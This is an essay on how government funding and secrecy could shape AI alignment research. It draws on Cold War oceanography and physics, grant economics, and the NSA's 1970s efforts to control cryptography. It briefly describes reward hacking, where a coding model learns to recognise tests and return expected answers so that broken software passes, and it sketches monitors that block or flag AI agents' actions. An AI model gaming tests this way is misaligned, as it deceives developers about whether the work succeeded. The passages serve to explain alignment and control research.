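# What Happens to Alignment Research When Governments Become Major Funders

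## Who pays for alignment research now?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Philanthropists and AI companies have paid for most of it so far, but governments, especially Britain's, have begun to pay as well. Unlike a foundation, a state can also forbid the researchers it funds from publishing. State funding, state secrecy or both reached cryptography, climate modeling and pathogen research decades ago, and those histories offer evidence about what alignment researchers should expect.

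### Alignment, interpretability and control

A company might train a model to write software by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers, which earns the reward but leaves the software broken. Alignment researchers try to close the gap between what a developer rewards and what the developer wants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, defines the field slightly more broadly in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, including work to prevent harmful side effects and to make sure that people can still oversee and control a system once it is in use.

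Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model, so that people can explain and check its behavior. A language model's inner workings are billions of numbers produced by training, not written by hand, and a programmer can learn almost nothing by reading them. Fortune describes the aim as looking inside models to learn why they generate their outputs. For example, a researcher might record a model's internal activity while it gives true answers and deliberately false ones, find a pattern that differs between the two, and try to use that pattern as a lie detector.

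Control research studies how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are bad, without needing to know what those aims are. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs this kind of monitoring on its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. One system checks actions before an agent takes them and can block them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that system stopped about one action in 47,000 during August 2026, out of more than a billion agent decisions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most urgent go to a human reviewer.

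Most funders treat interpretability and control as parts of one field, and their published totals seldom separate the two.

### How a state pays, and how it restricts

The most familiar form of state funding is the open grant. A public body announces a topic, researchers propose projects, reviewers rank them, and the winners normally publish their findings. AISI's Challenge Fund works this way. It totals £5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Much depends on who ranks the proposals. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the US administration has proposed letting political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal science money.

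A mission agency is a government body with a task of its own, such as defense or energy, and it contracts for research that serves that task. It usually sets the problem, and it can stop paying if the work drifts from its needs.

A government can also hire researchers directly. AISI is the clearest example in this field. According to DSIT, the British science and technology department that houses it, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In a laboratory like this, the government funds the work, employs the researchers, and decides what they can release.

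Finally, some support comes as compute, the processing power used to run experiments on large models. A university group without its own chips may need compute more than cash. Governments can provide it, but they can also receive it from companies. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), so their contribution could be worth twice the government's.

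Governments can restrict research in several ways. Classification legally limits information to people with government clearance, so colleagues without clearance can neither check a result nor build on it. In prepublication review, which may be voluntary or compulsory, a government body reads a paper before it is published. Export controls require a license to send listed goods or technical information abroad or to foreigners. Under American law, explaining controlled technology to a foreign student on an American campus can count as an export. Access rules govern who may handle a pathogen, a dataset or a model, and on what terms. These rules can determine who can do an experiment even when the paper describing it is unrestricted.

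A government can fund research without restricting the results. It can also restrict researchers it has never funded, because export controls apply equally to researchers on private salaries and those on public grants.

Research can also be kept secret without government involvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent part of 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR kept the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings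 depended on the redacted material. A government-funded alignment field is therefore more fairly compared with today's field, where commercial confidentiality already hides a good deal, than with fully open science.

### The philanthropic money

The largest identifiable funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation until recently called Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

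Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that began work under the name Sequent. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the nonprofit's founding to June 2026 and the grant's announcement to the second week of July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs, so about a third of the money may never arrive. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to outside alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start.

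Resolution argues that it is needed because the AI companies' experimental programs are unlikely to give confidence, before anyone trains a superhuman system, that things will go well. It wants to provide that confidence through mathematical theory and rigorous experiments, with AI doing much of the labor. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the initial conversation, and Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms. A government department would find it hard to match either the speed or the pay.

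Much of the rest of the independent field also relies on Coefficient Giving. Redwood Research, the laboratory that pioneered control research, is due to receive more than $70 million from it over two years. FAR.AI, another nonprofit laboratory, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters.

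The best available tally of philanthropic funding is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose entries add up to more than $500 million in 2025 and roughly $1.8 billion expected in 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are best guesses, a few grants appear twice, and the bulletin covers AI safety in general rather than alignment alone. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 figure, and the next two funders, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, together account for about a third.

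Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, infers that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how investors value those companies. The inference is fair, and it weakens any argument that treats private money as neutral and only state money as coming with conditions.

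### What the companies spend

The available figures are poor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026. The estimate covers only one week at one company and gives a share rather than an amount. Anthropic also cautions that safety research generally needs far less compute than training a leading model, so the share does not measure total effort.

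Converting that share into dollars takes some guessing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but part of that serves paying customers. If we assume, only for scale, that 25 percent went to research and development, 6 percent of that would be $150 million in three months, close to the whole Resolution grant. The true figure could be a good deal higher or lower, but company spending would still exceed that of the government programs unless this estimate is far too high.

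OpenAI gives no total for its spending on internal alignment work. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says that laboratories like its own should do the research that needs access to the newest models and a lot of compute, while outsiders should explore ideas that fit no company's plans.

### What governments spend

The main public program specifically for alignment is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its funding later grew to £27 million. The first round funded 60 projects from more than 800 applications across 42 countries, with grants between £50,000 and £1 million. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are trying to make AI training more predictable and so easier to steer.

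Only part of this money comes from governments. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists a coalition that includes British, Canadian and Australian public bodies; the companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic; and charitable backers such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The company says its contribution does not influence the selection process, which AISI runs around research topics it chooses.

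AISI's own budget is larger. DSIT (2025) plans to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. This covers all its work, including tests for cyber and biological misuse. In October 2026 the Treasury announced a further £120 million ($161 million, as converted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If spread evenly over the four years from 2026/27, this would raise the annual budget by half.

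The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has recently stopped publishing its research. The US government has much more money for AI in general, but the $5 billion that Kovac describes will promote the use of AI in science rather than research on making AI do what people intend.

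| Payer or program | Sum | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion | 2026, expected | technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| Grant to Resolution | $160 million, of which $108 million unconditional | single grant | alignment | Resolution |
| AISI | £60 million (about $80 million) | per year from 2026/27, before the new £120 million | the whole institute | DSIT |
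| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | first round | alignment, 60 projects | UK AISI |
| CAISSI | $10 million | per year | the whole center | ABC News |

These rows mix annual budgets with one-off awards, so the ratios are rough. But the unconditional part of one foundation's grant to one new nonprofit is three times the Alignment Project's funding, and would fund CAISSI for more than ten years.

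### Is any government a major funder yet?

A major funder here means one that pays for so much of a field that its withdrawal would change what most researchers do. Coefficient Giving easily qualifies. If it withdrew, Resolution would lose its only backer and Redwood would have to shrink or find another funder. The large AI companies also qualify, because they employ many of the researchers and own the models.

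No government funds so much alignment research that its withdrawal would redirect most of the remaining work. Britain comes closest. If AISI closed, the field would lose grants for 60 projects and a laboratory of more than 100 people, which would hurt, but most other projects would not change direction. The Alignment Project may already be the most important source of funding for some academics in mathematics or economics who have no ties to the philanthropic network, but AISI has said that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. AISI probably has more influence than its budget suggests, because it has agreements with the main developers for access to their models, and most outside researchers do not.

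The shift toward government funding has started but may not finish. If it does, it could affect the field's priorities, meaning the broad aims that get the most people and money. An agency worried about cyberattacks, for example, might favor control research over interpretability. The shift could also affect problem selection, meaning which questions individual researchers choose within a branch. Two interpretability groups with equal budgets can study quite different things, depending on whether the funder wants a working detector next year or an explanation of how models reason. Finally, it could affect publication norms, the field's shared rules on what to publish, when and to whom.

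None of these changes is bad in itself. Researchers who move to a newly funded topic leave other work behind, which is a loss, but the new topic may be better. A shift in what people study or publish becomes distortion when it makes the field worse at its stated aim, which for alignment is getting AI systems to do what people intend.

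## How does a large funder change what researchers study?

Academic researchers mostly choose their own topics, and funders seldom order them to change. A large funder still affects what a field studies when it decides which proposals to accept, whom to train, what equipment to buy and which results to reward. The fullest evidence of this comes from the United States during the Cold War, when the military paid for most research in several sciences. More recently, economists have measured how scientists respond when a funder offers money for research on a topic it has chosen.

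### From the budget to the laboratory

A funder influences research most directly by choosing which proposals to fund. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, splits this decision between review panels and institutes. According to *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2023), about 180 panels of scientists, each covering one kind of science, score the applications. The NIH's 27 institutes and centers, most of which cover a group of diseases, control the money. If Congress moved money from the cancer institute to the infectious disease institute, different proposals would win even if every reviewer gave the same scores.

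A mission agency can steer research more bluntly, by refusing a proposal. After the Second World War the US Navy became the main funder of American oceanography, because it needed to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones. The historian Naomi Oreskes studied the effects at three research institutions in her 2021 book *Science on a Mission*. *L'océan sous surveillance* (Jouvenet 2022), a review of the book, recounts an American oceanographer's 1965 proposal to use Alvin, a deep-diving research submarine, to observe a live giant squid in its natural environment. The Navy refused. A Japanese team made news in 2005 with the first such observation.

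Funding also affects who enters a field. The number of physics PhDs awarded in the United States grew twice as fast after the war as the number in all other fields combined, and later fell more sharply. In a lecture at MIT, the historian of physics Kaiser (2020) notes that the share of Americans of graduate-school age was shrinking when the number of PhDs grew fastest, so population cannot explain the boom. He credits deliberate policies and incentives. Women's share of undergraduate physics degrees fell from about a sixth in the 1930s to about 4 percent in the decades after the war. Much of Kaiser's evidence on women concerns prejudice in hiring, which predated military funding. Military funders restricted who could take part more directly through security clearance, which the Navy granted only to US citizens.

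A large funder can also drive researchers away. In the early 1960s, scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution rebelled against what they saw as the Navy's excessive say over its priorities, lost, and left. Those who stayed trained the next generation, which is one reason a funder's preferences can outlast its funding. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* reports that many Cold War oceanographers and their trainees struggled to reorient their research as the field came to depend less on the Navy.

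Researchers may also change their questions to suit a funder, and sometimes the new question is better. Sonar operators had trouble with the thermocline, a layer of the sea where temperature changes quickly with depth, which bends sound. *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of Oreskes's book, describes how the Navy's interest in this problem drew attention to the thermocline, which almost everyone else had ignored. That attention helped produce the Stommel-Arons model, a major theory of how water circulates in the deep ocean.

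A funder can change a researcher's question or only how she describes it, and it can be hard to tell which has happened. Suppose an alignment researcher who studies how a model represents its goals rewrites her proposal to be about detecting sabotage on government networks. The funder has changed her question if she drops her experiments on goals to collect data on network attacks, but not if she runs them as planned. Oreskes found that oceanographers did work the Navy needed and later described it as pure research. They did this more often than they gave pure research a naval excuse, which they jokingly called painting their projects blue.

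A funder that buys a general-purpose instrument may have little control over what people learn from it. The submersible Alvin's early jobs included salvage and acoustics, and in 1966 it helped recover an American hydrogen bomb that had fallen into the Mediterranean. In the 1970s, scientists took it to the mid-ocean ridge west of the Azores and found an active volcanic landscape where they had expected a quiet, barren seabed. Later dives studied hydrothermal vents and the animals living around them. Similarly, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons complex, paid for most of the country's large particle accelerators, and physicists used them to discover new particles almost monthly.

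Finally, the funder's idea of success affects what counts as a finished piece of work. The Navy needed detailed, regularly updated information about where sound would travel well, because those regions kept moving and a general explanation of the oceans would not have told a submarine captain where to hide. Deadlines also matter. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked a nationally representative sample of American academics how hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on researchers without tenure. Both longer and larger grants reduced the focus on speed. People may behave differently with a real grant, but these answers suggest that a funder can push researchers toward quick, safe projects without specifying a topic.

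### The dispute over Cold War physics

Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether this kind of influence damaged science, mostly in the case of physics. Paul Forman, who began the dispute, gathered all the figures he could on American physics between 1940 and 1960, and Kaiser summarizes them. Funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of World War II. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, although the civilian National Science Foundation had opened in between. Both percentages include the Atomic Energy Commission, which was civilian in name.

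Forman concluded that military funding had changed the character of physics. In his account, physicists had once aimed to understand the laws of nature, but under military patronage they drifted toward technical feats and gadgets. Wolfe notes in *Defending Cold War Science* that Forman called the effect of this funding on research agendas "distorting", and she largely agrees with him about how far the effect reached.

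Daniel Kevles disagreed, arguing in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics flourished under defense patronage and became more diverse. High-energy particle physics grew along with branches that had direct military uses, such as microelectronics. He also held that physicists kept control of their own intellectual agenda. His more basic objection was to the concept of distortion. He argued that physics has no fixed essence and is simply what physicists do, so there is no undistorted physics to compare with the real one. In his view, a claim of distortion depends on what might have happened, rather than on what historians can say did happen.

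Forman's percentages prove that physicists depended on the military, but physicists may still have studied what they wanted to. The accelerators are good evidence for Kevles, since the new particles had no evident military use. Forman's side has cases like nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light changes the behavior of the material it passes through. Physics Today's *Cold war science* reports Benjamin Wilson's argument that the whole field grew out of the prospect, in the early 1960s, of shooting down missiles with lasers. That example shows that the military changed the direction of physics, but not that it made physics worse. Wolfe cautions that historians who follow military money end up studying the areas the military cared about and leave out large parts of science.

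Kevles's conceptual objection to asking what physicists would have done without the military seems too strong. It would also rule out crediting the military with making physics flourish, because that is also a claim about what would otherwise have happened. The objection does show that anyone who alleges distortion must name an alternative and defend it.

Oreskes comes closer to doing this than Forman did, because she found specific projects that scientists proposed and the Navy turned down. She also concludes that oceanographers could have made climate change a central topic at any point from the 1950s through the 1970s, and that they neglected marine life, including the effects of underwater sound on it. When some oceanographers later wanted to use sound to measure the ocean's temperature, people worried about marine mammals fiercely opposed them, and the oceanographers had little research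 with which to answer.

Oreskes sees benefits as well as harm in the Navy's money. She told the House Natural Resources Committee that research done for military and political goals had provided the basic understanding of how the planet works. Jouvenet finds her case convincing, though he notes that she draws large conclusions from a small number of American institutions. Oreskes also blames the Navy for delaying the theory of plate tectonics, but that delay was caused by secrecy about seafloor data, not by the choice of what to fund.

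In Forman's account, influence runs from the patron to the scientists. Edwards (2000), in *The World in a Machine*, describes influence in both directions, which he calls "mutual orientation". Scientists steer their sponsors toward new techniques, and sponsors steer the scientists toward military uses. Edwards finds that this process usually set general directions rather than precise goals, and that grants were often only loosely linked to any military use.

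His examples include early computer weather forecasting and the work of Jay Forrester at MIT, who started a digital computer project called Whirlwind with Navy money in the 1940s. Few people then thought that a digital computer could control equipment in real time, because the machines were expensive and unreliable, and analog devices could do many of the same jobs. Forrester's group looked for military applications, partly because the military was funding the project, and its results gave the military new ideas about command and control. Whirlwind became the core of SAGE, an air defense system completed by 1961 that used radar data to plot courses for fighters to intercept bombers. Neither the Navy nor Forrester had planned such a system when Whirlwind began.

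If Edwards is right, researchers help shape the aims of the funder that supports them. Alignment researchers who advise a ministry on which problems matter are in a position like Forrester's. They may persuade the ministry to care about their questions, but they may also come to prefer questions it can use.

### The price of a new topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) tries to measure how much money it takes to get biomedical researchers to change topics, which historians can seldom determine even when they can show that a field moved. The study uses NIH calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as therapies for opioid abuse or pediatric brain tumors, each with roughly $2 million to $3 million set aside. According to the American Council on Science and Health, Myers judged whether a call was close to a scientist's past work by comparing the wording of the scientist's published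 abstracts with that of the call's objectives.

He then looked at who applied. In simplified form, we can write the appeal of a call to a scientist as

appeal = *a* × money − *b* × distance from past work

The data on applications give estimates of *a* and *b*, and *b*/*a* is the money needed to make up for one unit of distance. Myers's full model also accounts for scientists considering how many others will compete.

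Whether scientists applied for a grant depended far more on how close the call was to their existing work than on the money offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. The abstract of Myers's earlier working paper on the same research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which it calls a qualitatively small difference, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019) estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change 30 percent of their science, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. Yet Myers also says that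 changes of this size are common, so scientists must often move for reasons other than the grant on offer.

Myers also checked whether winning a grant changed scientists' work. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

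These results suggest that a call for research on a chosen topic mostly attracts scientists who already work on something similar, and that they stay on the topic for about as long as the money lasts. Such calls may still be worth the extra cost, because the published paper finds that they attracted more productive scientists. The dollar figures may be much too high for alignment. Biomedical scientists have years of specialized training and a laboratory built around one line of work, while an alignment researcher can often turn to a new question with the same models and much of the same code. If the figures did carry over, the Alignment Project's largest grants, at £1 million, would lead few established researchers to move far from their current topics.

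Another study of government grants, published by Myers and Lanahan in 2022 and summarized in Myers's 2023 lecture slides, shows how far the results can spread from the intended topic. The US Department of Energy gives small companies between $150,000 and $1 million to invent things that the department specifies. Some states add 25 to 100 percent to the award, so companies there receive extra money for reasons that should be unrelated to how promising their technology is. Using this extra money, Myers and Lanahan estimated that an additional $1 million leads to about three more patents worldwide. Only 37 percent of these patents were in the areas of technology that best matched the department's request, and the companies that received the grants accounted for only 26 percent.

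According to the same slides, a 2019 study of the NIH by Azoulay and colleagues found that $10 million of funding led to 2.3 more patents by private companies. Half of all the additional patents were for diseases other than the intended one. Patents are a poor guide to what researchers chose to study, and for alignment they would be nearly useless. But the two studies weaken the assumption that money for one topic benefits only that topic. Myers and Lanahan also estimate that an agency that counted only patents linked to its grants by citations would miss about half of the spillovers, the benefits that reach people other than the grant recipients.

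### What the other topics lose

Whether new money for one topic reduces work on others depends on where the new researchers come from. Suppose a field has 200 researchers, 40 on one topic and 160 on everything else, and a government then pays for 60 new posts on the first topic.

| New posts filled from the field's other topics | Researchers on the funded topic | Researchers on other topics | Loss to other topics | Whole field |
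|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 100 | 100 | 60 (37.5%) | 200 |
| 30 | 100 | 130 | 30 (about 19%) | 230 |
| None | 100 | 160 | 0 | 260 |

The funded topic grows from 40 people to 100 in every row, so a government that counted only the posts it had filled could not tell the rows apart. If all the recruits come from other topics in the field, the field does not grow, and those topics lose more than a third of their people. If all the recruits come from outside the field, the other topics keep all their people, but their share of the field still falls from 80 percent to about 62 percent.

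The table leaves out several things. The recruits' old employers may hire replacements, which would make the loss temporary. The losses may also fall unevenly. A topic with 160 researchers can lose 30 and continue, but a group of 12 that loses its 8 most experienced members may have to stop. And some of the 60 recruits might already work on the funded topic. In that case the state has mostly changed who pays their salaries, unless their former funder uses the money it saves to hire other people.

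*Defensive Hiring* estimates, using data on inventors applying for patents, that the elasticity of the supply of researchers fell from 0.17 in 1970–1995 to 0.07 in 1996–2019. At 0.07, a 10 percent rise in pay brings in only 0.7 percent more researchers. This favors the upper rows of the table, at least in the short run. But a small field can grow by recruiting from a larger one even if the total number of researchers barely changes. Alignment can recruit from machine learning, mathematics and computer security, so its supply of researchers is probably much more elastic. The people most needed to train newcomers are scarcer, and new posts could easily draw them away from training.

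### A test for distortion

A shift in research counts as a distortion if it makes the field worse. Whether it does depends on what we compare the field with and whose aims we judge it by.

We can compare a funded field with what it would have been without the money. By that standard the Navy almost certainly helped oceanography, since it paid for ships, instruments and expeditions that nobody else was offering. We can also compare it with what the same money would have produced under different rules, for instance if a civilian agency had asked oceanographers what they most wanted to know. By that standard the neglect of marine life looks like a real loss. But the second comparison is only useful if someone would plausibly have provided the money, and Congress, which funded the Navy to find submarines, might not have voted a similar sum to study marine life. A funder's defenders tend to use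 the first comparison and its critics the second, so they can disagree about whether it distorted research even when they agree on the facts.

For alignment, the field without government money is the one that foundations and AI companies already steer.

We have to judge a funder's influence by the field's own aim. If we judged Cold War oceanography by the Navy's aims, refusing the squid project would be sound management. But the Woods Hole rebels wanted to understand the oceans in their full physical, chemical and biological complexity, and the refusal hindered that. Kevles's objection has some force in physics, where people can dispute whether the field has any aim beyond what physicists choose to do. It has less force in alignment, which is defined by a practical goal. Alignment researchers disagree about which work serves that goal, and a funder does not distort the field merely by backing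 one side.

Evidence of a funder's influence should come from records made at the time wherever possible. Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that dependence on one dominant funder can change what scientists say about their own motives, through shared ideology or self-deception. A researcher's later assurance that the money made no difference is therefore weak evidence. Better evidence includes rejected proposals, projects that researchers abandoned when a grant ended, and the work of similar groups abroad with other funders.

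Suppose the 60 new posts are for building tools that detect deception by AI models, and 30 of the recruits come from mathematical work on why training produces deceptive models. We would first ask whether anyone would have kept funding the mathematical work. If its only grant was about to end, the new posts displaced very little. If a foundation had been ready to renew it, we would ask whether the field is now closer to making AI systems do what people intend than it would have been with the mathematical work and fewer detection tools. This may take years to learn, but a funder could start by recording where its recruits came from and what work they stopped doing.

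## What happened when the NSA sought a say in cryptography research?

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, almost no one else in the United States worked on advanced cryptography, the science of secret codes. Then university researchers entered the field, several with grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds basic research. Between 1975 and 1982, the NSA tried several ways to influence what these researchers studied and published. Most failed, and the agency ended up with a small grant program and a voluntary arrangement for reading papers before publication.

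### A say in civilian grants

In June 1975 an NSF grantee who also worked with the NSA told the foundation that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. Fred Weingarten, the NSF official in charge, stopped making new grants in the field while he asked the foundation's lawyers whether this was true. Six days later the lawyers replied that they could find no such law, and the NSA's own legal office knew of none, according to the House Committee on Government Operations in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

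Cryptography research became much more important in November 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver safely. With a public-key system, a person publishes one key that anyone can use to encode a message to her, and keeps a second key private to decode it. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA after their initials.

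The NSA had read and approved the NSF grant application that helped fund Rivest's work. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest had not yet helped invent RSA when he applied, so there was probably little for a reviewer to spot.

In April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten replied that he had already checked. They agreed instead that the NSF would send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. Weingarten would not accept secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

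The two agencies soon disagreed about the terms of their agreement. Corry wrote to thank the NSF for its willingness to consider the "security implications" of proposals. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division, told his superiors that he had promised no such thing and did not feel qualified to do it. That November he wrote to Corry that the foundation would treat the NSA's comments as ordinary reviews, and that applicants could have unsigned copies on request. These terms made it hard for the NSA to block a proposal for reasons hidden from the applicant.

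The Office of Naval Research, a military funder that had also helped pay for RSA, gave way more readily. According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an NSA history since declassified, the NSA's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, went to see the office's head to secure a commitment that it would coordinate future grants of this kind with the NSA.

### A letter and two patents

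In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell. He warned that publishing or presenting work on cryptography might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. Johnson agrees, but adds that Meyer had been urging the agency to use export rules, one of several options it was considering.

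Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go ahead. Schwartz thought publication was legal, but cautioned that if a court convicted Hellman, the university couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. In October the students stood on stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

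The government did use its powers over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there whose research the NSF had supported. Six months later the Patent Office, acting for the NSA, ordered him to keep it secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which carried wartime secrecy orders on patents into peacetime. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone but federal agents how the device worked. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal.

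After public protests, the Patent Office lifted the order in June 1978. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He had personally approved a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler designed by a group of Seattle inventors, even though his reviewers disagreed about whether it deserved secrecy. He told *Science* that, when in doubt, the agency should "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted the scrambler order in October, and Inman began requiring a board of senior staff to approve future orders.

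An NSA panel gave Inman three options for dealing with academic cryptography: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He tried Congress first. The agency's lawyers drafted a bill that would let a new board restrict sensitive cryptologic information for up to five years and would punish violations with up to five years in prison. Both Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls, and Johnson calls the bill "basically dead on arrival". Inman was openly disappointed. In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, he said he was concerned that the government had too little power over private cryptography, a remark quoted in Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*.

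### The Inman letters

The idea that the NSA should fund university cryptography came from the NSF. In September 1978 the foundation's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA start an unclassified program of perhaps $2 million to $3 million, and told Inman that NSF support "would undoubtedly be shifted" in response. Inman found the proposal "most attractive". Atkinson wanted to avoid a clash over sensitive projects, but for researchers his proposal meant that a funder with an interest in secrecy might replace one that encouraged publication.

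In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had concluded that openly publishing their probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men contact the agency about funding. On August 14 an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official said it was an "interagency matter", the kind of answer Weingarten had tried to rule out three years earlier.

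Inman called Adleman the next day to offer NSA money. He told *Science* that the two proposals had looked like good ones to start the agency's own program, and did not mention the security objection in his letters. Adleman turned him down. He had applied to the NSF, and he worried that if the NSA wanted to classify his work and he refused, he could lose his funding without due process. Rivest complained that the NSA was stretching the definition of cryptography to cover basic computer science. He said Adleman's research concerned what makes a computation hard or easy.

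In November the NSF announced that it would keep funding cryptography while coordinating with the NSA, and in December it approved Adleman's grant with a new condition. Adleman had to tell the foundation immediately about any results that might require classification, let it review them before he published, and wait up to 60 days for a decision. If the government classified the work, he had to help it secure his notes and papers. The NSF could not classify anything itself, so it would pass such results to an agency that could.

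MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the clause because it conflicted with university policy. MIT also considered the clause unnecessary because the university already sent the NSA its cryptography papers when it sent them to other experts for comment. The NSF and MIT negotiated milder wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

The White House eventually decided that both the NSA and the NSF would fund cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The NSA made its first open grant in fiscal 1982. Hellman, one of the agency's best-known critics, was among the first applicants, so some researchers clearly didn't object to the money itself. But Adleman could refuse it only because the NSF still funded cryptography. If the NSA had become the sole funder, as it proposed in 1980, it could have reviewed every proposal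 for secrecy. Researchers who avoided NSA money could still have to accept restrictions, however, as they did under the 60-day clause.

### Voluntary review

Inman also tried persuasion. At Berkeley he spent an hour with hostile professors in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf", until the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked them to suppose that Inman was telling the truth and to say how they would deal with the problem. They then began to discuss possible compromises. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, agreed to set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, and the NSF paid for it. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

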